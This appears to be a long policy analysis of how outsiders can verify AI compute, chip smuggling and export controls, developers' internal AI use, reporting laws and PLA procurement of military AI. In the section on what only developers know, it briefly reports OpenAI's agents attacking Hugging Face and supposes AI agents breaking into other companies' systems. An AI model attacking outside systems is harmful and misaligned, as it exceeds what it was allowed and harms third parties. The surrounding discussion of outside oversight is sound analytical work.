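From the summer until late November 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of Colossus 2 at 946 MW. For a quick estimate of what the site could train, suppose that each chip needs 2 kilowatts, which gives 473,000 chips. If each performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and achieves 35 percent of that for 90 days, the total is:

473,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

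The assumption of 2 kilowatts per chip is close. Epoch AI quotes a SpaceX filing to investors that lists two clusters of 110,000 chips and one of at least 220,000, or at least 440,000 in all. Dividing 946 MW by 440,000 gives 2.15 kilowatts per chip, including a share of the other equipment. This is not an independent check, because Epoch AI relied on the filing to reach 946 MW, but its calculations from cooling and power supply gave fairly similar figures of about 850 and 900 MW.

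The assumed speed is probably too low. Epoch AI credits the site with 2.20 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations per second, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. The quick estimate's 2.5 × 10¹⁵ is about right for 16-bit numbers, but Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers.

The 35 percent is a guess. This share, called utilisation, is below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given task and cluster as an unsolved research problem. Data centres draw 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, but electricity use is a poor measure of utilisation because chips also use power while waiting for data. The 90 days are also a guess, since developers decide how long to train.

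With the better chip count and speed, the estimate almost doubles to 6.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption is varied and the others stay the same.

| Change | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None: 440,000 chips, 8-bit numbers, 35% utilisation, 90 days | 6.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit numbers | 3.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilisation of 20% or 50% | 3.4 × 10²⁷ or 8.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Training for 60 or 120 days | 4.0 × 10²⁷ or 8.0 × 10²⁷ |
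| Only a third of the chips | 2.0 × 10²⁷ |

If every chip is working on one model, the low assumptions together give 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the high ones give 1.1 × 10²⁸, ten times as much. With a third of the chips, the low end falls to about 4 × 10²⁶. All of these exceed the cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in the earlier treaty example, which reporting rules for developers have also used as a threshold. On the central assumptions, the whole site could reach that cap in 36 hours. An estimate with a tenfold range can therefore still show whether a site could exceed a treaty limit, if the site is far enough above or below it.

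The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 27 November and at 1,246 MW three days later, with a third more compute. The new chips may have started work earlier, since the database changes only when someone updates it. The central estimate would now be about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a year-old figure for the largest site would be too low by a factor of about three.

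### Who uses the chips, and for what

The owner of a data centre may not be its user. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, but in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the site's capacity. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor. An analyst who assumed that SpaceXAI used all the capacity at both sites would greatly overestimate what it could train. Such deals are often secret, and satellite images would not reveal them.

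Renting also distorts comparisons between countries. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia* (Singh, 2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If so, even a perfect count of the chips inside China would need a third added to it to give the true total for 2026, and a half for 2027. A count of the chips in Malaysia would overestimate that country's capacity, because it would include chips that Chinese companies use.

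Trade records show that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the United States tightened its controls on exports to China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Their economies are too small to explain so many chips, but the records don't show whether Chinese customers rented the chips or smugglers shipped them onward.

The 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP could train one very large model or generate up to 30 trillion answers of 1,000 tokens each with the 100-billion-parameter model from the first section. Outsiders could not tell how the site used them. Most large sites probably do some of both, and developers also need chips for experiments that never become products.

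For military work, purchase notices in which Chinese military buyers ask for particular American chips say more than any photograph of a data centre.

Better algorithms will also make large projects harder to spot. By the upper-bound estimates discussed earlier, a model that now needs all 440,000 chips would need only 4,400 to 44,000 in 2030, which would use 9 to 95 MW. Epoch AI is most likely to miss sites of that size.

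### Estimating how many chips smugglers move

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. No customs office records smuggled chips, so analysts have to infer the number.

One way to estimate the number of smuggled chips is to add up known cases and adjust for undetected ones. If court cases and press reports account for 20,000 chips, the total is 100,000 if one in five smuggled chips is detected, or 200,000 if one in ten is. The detection rate is largely guesswork, and it affects the estimate as much as the number of known cases does.

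Another way is to subtract the chips analysts can find from the chips companies sold. Suppose sellers shipped 400,000 chips to a country and analysts located data centres there with room for 300,000. The missing 100,000 might be in China, in a warehouse or in a building the analysts overlooked. If the estimate of 300,000 could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the number missing could be anywhere from less than zero to about 186,000.

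Press reports often contain a large number that is not an estimate of smuggling. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a company that rents out computing capacity from Singapore. Some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 each, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. That is the most Megaspeed could have diverted from those deals, and the true number may be zero. Megaspeed has said that it complies with US export controls, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*.

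Evidence from the models is also ambiguous. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. Even if he is right, the companies could have used chips smuggled into China or rented chips in Singapore.

### Checking where a chip is

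Inspectors could count chips in person, or they could check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to a server. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply 10 milliseconds after sending its message, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since the network may have been busy. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the location.

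The weak point of these location checks is the chip's key, because someone who extracted it could install it on a computer in Singapore and make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that such checks probably need better protection against tampering than chips have now. They would also need new chips, or an extra processor beside each existing one, so the millions already sold would be hard to include.

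The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exporters to use some form of location check. National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access* reports that three House committee chairmen asked on 12 November 2026 for the act to become part of the annual defence bill. A location check would not reveal who rents the chip, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass even if a company in Beijing used it every day.

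### What the November 2026 restrictions could reveal

The US Commerce Department tried to close that gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will rent a "significant" amount of compute to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

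The Commerce Department measures compute in total processing performance, or TPP, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The threshold for renting is 12 million TPP, or about 750 such chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 35 percent utilisation, a customer with 750 H100s would need six years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. At this threshold, the department should hear about many customers that are nowhere near training a frontier model.

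American-owned companies can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must include the parties and their ultimate parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. Few outside analysts have comparable data. Exporters must also keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the exporter must presume a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026).

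These records go to the Commerce Department or stay with the companies, so independent researchers may never see them. Other governments are collecting data too. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

Figures for chip imports and electricity use would be useful together. A data centre that imported 10,000 chips of the kind used at Colossus 2 would need about 21 MW for its IT equipment and about 30 MW of total capacity, including cooling. It would normally draw 18 to 24 MW on average. If it drew only 9 MW, an official would have good reason to visit and ask where the chips were.

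A legal limit on chip sales is weaker evidence of computing power than a record of deliveries. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a chip such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau cannot exceed half its shipments to US customers. If US customers took 400,000, the limit would be 200,000, but actual sales could be far lower. The Straits Times reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" from China.

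### Reasons to hide

Before the controls, a Chinese company that bought American chips had little reason to hide the purchase and some reason to boast about it. Now it may buy through a shell company, name someone else as the customer, or spread its rentals over several data centres so that each stays below the threshold. The November rule covers the last tactic by adding up the capacity of "linked" data centres that share work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese and other restricted customers from the rest. This can be legal, but an analyst comparing records from before and after the rule could mistake the separation for a fall in Chinese use.

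The US government also maintains that some rentals of computing capacity to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, although officials had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls. The government has asked companies to report their own violations. A company that does so helps complete the record but admits to breaking the law. It may prefer to wait, especially since the law firm WilmerHale doubts that the government has the legal authority for every part of the rule.

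Export controls may still help with treaty verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that they can concentrate chips in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part. The benefit depends on how far China can replace American chips with its own, as Bessent says it is trying to do. American export records will not cover Huawei chips in a Chinese data centre, so analysts would have to find the building and count its cooling fans to estimate its computing power.

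## Getting information from AI companies

Cooling fans and export records can show how much computing a company could do, but not how it uses that capacity. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public learned of them in November from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because Anthropic had let METR look at its internal data.

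### What only the developer knows

Developers know how large their next training run will be and when it will start. They also know what their unreleased models can do, and the most capable model in a country may be one that no outsider has used.

AI companies also know how they use models internally. In August 2026, Anthropic's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) working at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Testing a finished model just before its release does not cover this use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise long before release. It gives the example of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July.

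An AI developer knows which armed forces are its customers, though it may know little about how they use its models on classified networks. It also knows about near misses. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, that company may notice and complain, but nobody outside the developer will hear about a failed attempt.

### Four ways to ask

Governments can rely on companies to share information voluntarily, require them to report it, send auditors to check particular claims, or have evaluators work inside the company, usually called "embedded" evaluators. The grades below are rough judgements.

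| Method | Detail | Speed | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | Whatever the company chooses | Fast when it suits the company | Low | Low |
| Compulsory reporting | Limited to the items on the list | Hours to months | Low to medium: the company writes the report, but lying is punishable | Medium: one office holds several companies' secrets |
| Audit | High on the questions asked | Weeks to months | Medium to high, depending on who pays and who edits | Medium |
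| Resident evaluators | Highest, including things nobody thought to ask about | Days, if they may report at once | Medium: they depend on their host for access | High |

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how a voluntary statement can mislead without being false. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning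 threshold.

Giving more people access to developers' information raises the risk of leaks. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that developers fear evaluators will take secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government office that held every developer's training plans would be an even more attractive target.

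### The rules in December 2026

These are the main reporting duties in the European Union, two American states and China.

| Law | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP (Article 51) | Notice of passing the threshold (52); technical documentation (53); risk assessment and serious incidents (55) | AI Office of the European Commission | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (101) |
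| California, SB 53 | Model trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP; the fullest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, model reports and summaries of risk from internal use (section 22757.12); incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger (22757.13) | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority in urgent cases | Up to $1 million per violation (22757.15) |
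| New York, RAISE Act (General Business Law, Article 44-B), from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Safety framework; incidents within 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Public service that could sway opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing (Article 17); on inspection, training data and how the algorithm works (19) | Cyberspace Administration and other regulators | Penalties under data and cybersecurity laws, or suspension of the service (21) |

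The AI Office has been able to enforce the European rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents companies that provide these models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which seems less likely because it was a Saturday.

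One set of questions covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and at least some of those questions went to developers of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Press reports often merge the two. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), for instance, says the Commission is reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, but that number is probably too high.

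It is also unclear how binding these first requests were. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under the Act's rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. But for general-purpose models, Article 101 also allows fines for failing to comply with a request, so a developer that ignored the letter would risk a fine.

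If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The Commission is building secure test facilities for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to a spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The process is slow, and officials were still reading the replies on 11 October, seven weeks after the first letters.

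California's most unusual requirement is that companies submit a summary of risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summary can only be as good as the company's own assessment. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outside analysts will not see those reports. Chinese inspectors can ask for more technical detail than Californian officials can, but Beijing publishes little beyond lists of registered services, so a rival government learns which models are on the market but almost nothing about how developers trained them.

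Article 52 of the EU Act comes closest to revealing planned training runs, because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 would have gone further, requiring quarterly reports from any company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP in the next six months. The reports would also have covered large computing clusters, security measures, who held the finished parameters, and the results of safety tests. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the Biden order it was based on.

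### The White House accord and the resident evaluators

Since then, the US government has relied on voluntary commitments from companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* stresses that the companies still largely decide what outsiders see. A company can drop out of the accord without breaking the law.

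Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had gone further two weeks earlier, promising to embed evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it had run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic also pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

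Evaluators' right to publish was harder to settle than their access. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports. Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR.

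UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR's six staff have the top level, which includes company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask for the removal of customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information was removed and whether it agrees with the removal.

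OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this, but employees who believe the claim will be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

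### Military and national-security exemptions

A treaty negotiator would learn little about military AI from any of these regimes. Article 2(3) of the EU Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A developer that sells the same model to a bank and an army still has to document the model, because it is also on the civilian market. But the targeting system that the army builds on the model is exempt, and the developer does not have to list its customers in the documentation. A model built only for an army and never sold on the European market would probably fall outside the Act altogether.

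California's law has no general military exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer could therefore omit the risks of lawful Pentagon use from its assessment. Section 22757.12 also lets companies redact published documents to protect national security. Article 2 of China's measures limits them to services offered to the public, so a Chinese company can supply a model privately to the armed forces without filing under them.

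Resident evaluators might learn who the military customers are, but Anthropic can remove customer data from METR's reports. A government can get this information about its own forces by putting reporting duties in its contracts. It can't impose those duties on a rival's suppliers, whose customers it most wants to know about.

The exemptions are understandable, because EU members have kept control of national security and a public register of military models would help an enemy choose targets. But a treaty on military AI would need its own reporting duty, because stricter enforcement of the existing laws would not cover what they exempt.

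### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Companies can also publish measurements that no law requires. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype index of how much of the company's research and development is done by AI. The index uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

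Anthropic rated less than 1 percent of this work AL4 in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. In August, it rated more than 90 percent AL3 or above and none AL5. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

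Small rating errors matter because so much of the work is just below AL4. If 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above and the raters wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 was about 19 percent. If they misrated one in four, it was about 5 percent. The low February figure suggests that the raters didn't make this error so often, but only if the same model rated both months and February already had plenty of AL3 work that could be misrated.

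The best outside evidence measures the speed of progress instead. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It attributed most of this acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Progress on messier tasks, which are harder to grade, may have been slower.

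The two results are compatible. If AI had done 26 percent of the work instantly and the other work had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The rest of a twofold speedup would have to come mostly from work in which AI only assists, and Anthropic's staff told METR much the same.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's progress sped up by far less. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic's survey had too few respondents to show much and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

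Readers cannot check METR's estimate either. The assessment began before the October agreement, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is serious, but it also suits a company that was about to sell shares to the public. Giving a government auditor a confidential, unredacted copy would avoid most of the danger.

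An auditor of the index would need the records, the instructions given to the rating model, and the version used each month. The auditor should draw the sample, because Anthropic's choice of records could leave out teams that use AI less. People who had not seen the original ratings would then rate the tasks again. About 300 tasks are enough to estimate a share near 26 percent to within five percentage points.

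The auditor would also need to know how the index weights tasks. Suppose AI leads 26 out of 100 tasks, and those 26 would each take a person two hours, while the other 74 would each take ten. AI then leads 26 percent of the tasks, but they account for less than 7 percent of the total working time.

METR's access is a good model for collecting the remaining evidence. METR saw internal benchmark scores, compute use, spending on agents and counts of code changes, and interviewed about 15 key staff, although Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. An auditor enforcing a limit on AI-led research would also need a record of the time each person spent on supervision. Otherwise, a company could report AL4 work as AL3 by having an engineer approve every step without reading it.

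## Establishing what armed forces buy and use

Reporting laws for AI developers exempt most military use, so outsiders have to infer what AI armed forces have from evidence of what they buy, test and use. This evidence varies greatly in what it proves. A crashed drone with target-recognition software in its memory shows that troops have military AI, whereas a general's speech about intelligent warfare does not.

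### A ladder of evidence

Analysts can rank evidence by how close it comes to showing military integration, the movement of AI from purchase and testing into units, plans and operations.

| Rung | Typical evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | White papers, speeches, doctrine | Leaders want AI, or want others to think so | Whether anyone has the money or the technology |
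| Request for proposal | Published tender | One office wants a particular product | Whether anyone can build it, and whether the office buys it |
| Contract award | Award notice, sometimes with a price | The buyer has committed itself to a supplier | Whether the product works or ever arrives |
| Test | Trial report, footage of an exercise | Some version worked in conditions the tester chose | How it performs with ordinary troops and a real enemy |
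| Delivery to units | Photographs, training courses, users' accounts | Troops have it | How often they use it, and for what |
| Use in operations | Wreckage, logs, accounts by participants | Troops used it at least once | How much it mattered, and what people decided themselves |

The bottom rung, a stated goal, is the easiest to observe. According to *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into warfare, first appeared in a defence white paper in 2015. The white paper proved that Beijing had adopted the goal, but not that any unit had the software. In October 2020, China's ground force ordered $900,000 of "drone swarm targets", which is evidence two rungs higher. The force had committed money to something involving swarms, but the contract does not make clear what kind of engagement it had in mind or show that the targets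 arrived.

Evidence can also appear out of order. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic has said it put frontier models on classified US government networks in June 2024. The Pentagon did not announce its contract with the company, worth up to $200 million, until July 2025, so an analyst who waited for that announcement would have been about a year late. Armed forces can also get a model inside another supplier's product, or download one that its developer has released publicly. In either case, there may be no notice naming the developer. The absence of one kind of evidence, such as a contract announcement, is therefore weak evidence that a system is not in use.

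### The 343 Chinese contracts

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have published records of many of their purchases online, and CSET has used these records for three studies. For the first, Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 records from 30 March to 1 December 2020. The records included requests, inquiries, cancellations and 21,086 award notices for equipment, 18,354 of them public.

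The team searched the names of the public contracts for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. It then removed 180 false matches, such as military education contracts that matched "learning" and factory machinery contracts that matched "automatic". This left 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy. Like any keyword search, this one probably missed some AI contracts.

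The study's best-known figure is that 1.9 percent of the PLA's public contracts were related to AI, or 343 of 18,354 public award notices. Dividing 343 by all 66,207 records in the collection gives 0.5 percent, but that figure means little because the records also include requests and cancellations. Dividing by all 21,086 awards, including classified ones, gives 1.6 percent, which is too low if any of the classified awards involved AI.

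State-owned arms companies and research institutes, which buy everything from ball bearings to toilet seats, awarded most of the public contracts. The PLA's five service branches awarded only 3,726, but about one in 20 of those was related to AI. That share is a better measure of what fighting units were buying than the 1.9 percent.

Vehicles made up the largest group, with 121 contracts, followed by intelligence and surveillance with 63, maintenance and logistics with 38, and information and electronic warfare with 29. The vehicle count is uncertain because Chinese engineers often use "unmanned" and "autonomous" interchangeably, and the team found it hard to tell a remotely piloted aircraft from one that flies itself. Without the vehicles, the AI share falls to 1.2 percent.

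Fedasiuk and colleagues also estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They multiplied its equipment budget, about $86 billion, by 1.9 percent, the AI share of contracts. This works only if AI contracts are about as large as other equipment contracts. Only 205 of the 343 notices gave a price, and the average was $240,000. At that price, all 343 would come to about $82 million for eight months, or $123 million for a year. The rest of the $1.6 billion would have to come from purchases missing from the notices. That is possible, since the team thinks the most expensive projects are classified, but the figure is then a guess, although they present it as a minimum.

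### Who sells AI to the PLA

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) looked at the suppliers. They identified 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They classified each notice with both a keyword search and a language model, and a person decided when the two disagreed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" included hardware that might enable AI, such as specialised chips, and any collection, processing or labelling of data.

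The notices named 1,560 winners. The team studied the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's when the subsidiary's website disclosed the connection. Almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of these companies had started after 2010. Most of them were not under US sanctions, which matters for export controls.

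Whether the newcomers are overtaking the old arms industry depends on whether one counts contracts or their value. The newcomers won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But the state-owned companies' average contract was more than four times as large, and their contracts with a published price totaled $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for the newcomers. The largest supplier by number of contracts was a research institution, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 92, just ahead of the state-owned electronics group CETC with 90. Some of the newcomers probably have state backing too, since the team relied on what companies said about themselves.

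All three kinds of supplier won just over 60 percent of the contracts for which they were listed as bidders. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state-owned companies face real competition, but acknowledge that the data are incomplete. Each notice lists at most three bidders, so many losing bids are missing. If small companies often finish fourth or lower, their success rate looks much better than it is.

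The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though the study gives the increase as 16 percent. The team could not compare the full years because it lacked a set of contracts from January to April 2023. The later study also covers three times as many months as the earlier one and uses a wider definition and a different search method, so the difference between their counts does not show that AI purchases have grown eightfold since 2020.

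Prices were missing from 767 of the 2,857 notices. The other 2,090 totaled $535.5 million, an average of $256,000 each. If the unpriced contracts were the same size on average, the total would be about $730 million over two years, or $365 million a year. That annual figure is less than a quarter of the $1.6 billion that the 2021 study suggested, despite a broader definition and four more years of development. Either most of the PLA's AI spending is missing from the notices or the earlier estimate was too high, but the notices alone aren't enough to determine which.

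### What the PLA asks for

The third CSET study uses evidence one rung lower on the ladder but provides much more detail. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024. A language model translated them into English and extracted the main facts. The researchers then read a large subset, referring to the Chinese text in their analysis. They concentrated on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later.

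Some requests are surprisingly frank. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find American ships and submarines, produce and detect deepfakes, or predict political events from news and social media. The team thinks the PLA is especially interested in software that supports decisions because its leaders doubt their officers' judgement.

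Most of the requests had small budgets, many gave the supplier only three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. This looks like experimentation, and buyers who experiment widely expect many projects to fail. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a related article in which the same researchers say that the PLA lacks much of the data it needs for military AI, such as classified images of military equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. A request for target-recognition software may therefore show that the PLA lacks that capability.

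Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task or technique, because many were too vague and others covered several tasks at once. They also say the documents do not show whether any proposal led to a working system. One project can produce a notice of intent, a request for quotations and an open tender, and its award may never appear in public, so the 2,857 awards from the same period do not mean that about a third of the 9,000 requests succeeded.

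The requests are better evidence about chips. The items requested include Nvidia and AMD processors and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, published by CSET in April 2026, uses procurement documents to support its argument. A request for a particular American chip shows that a military buyer wanted it and probably thought a supplier could get it, but not that the chip arrived.

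### Secret purchases and vanished documents

The public notices omit an unknown amount of procurement. In the 2020 collection, the PLA had marked about 12 percent of award notices as confidential or secret, compared with 30 percent of bid solicitations and 52 percent of statements of technical requirements. It seems to have been more willing to reveal that it had bought something than to explain what it needed. These shares cover only purchases recorded on the websites. The most secret programmes probably left no record there, so adding 12 percent to the totals would not correct them.

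Public access to these records also appears to be shrinking. Probasco and colleagues report that the requests they studied are no longer accessible online. Partly for that reason, and partly because the documents are sensitive, they do not cite individual requests and ask readers with questions to contact them. For the 2021 study, CSET put the raw contract data on GitHub, a public site for sharing code and data, where anyone could check the count.

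Beijing may have removed the documents because it noticed who was reading them, but websites also routinely delete old tenders. As with missing papers, the first check is whether unrelated records, such as furniture tenders, have disappeared too. The batch missing from early 2023 is weaker evidence of deliberate removal, since an error in collecting the documents could explain the gap.

The PLA publishes these tenders partly to reach companies that have never worked for the military, and such companies win hundreds of the contracts. It would lose this competition if it stopped publishing entirely. But it could move the tenders to a site open only to registered Chinese suppliers, which would keep most of the competition and shut out foreign analysts. Anyone who depends on these records should save a dated copy of each notice on the day it appears.

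### American contracts with model developers

The United States publishes far more, but its documents are usually weaker evidence than they seem. In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The $800 million total is therefore a limit on spending and doesn't show how much was spent.

A lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act has since produced more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, much of it blacked out. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

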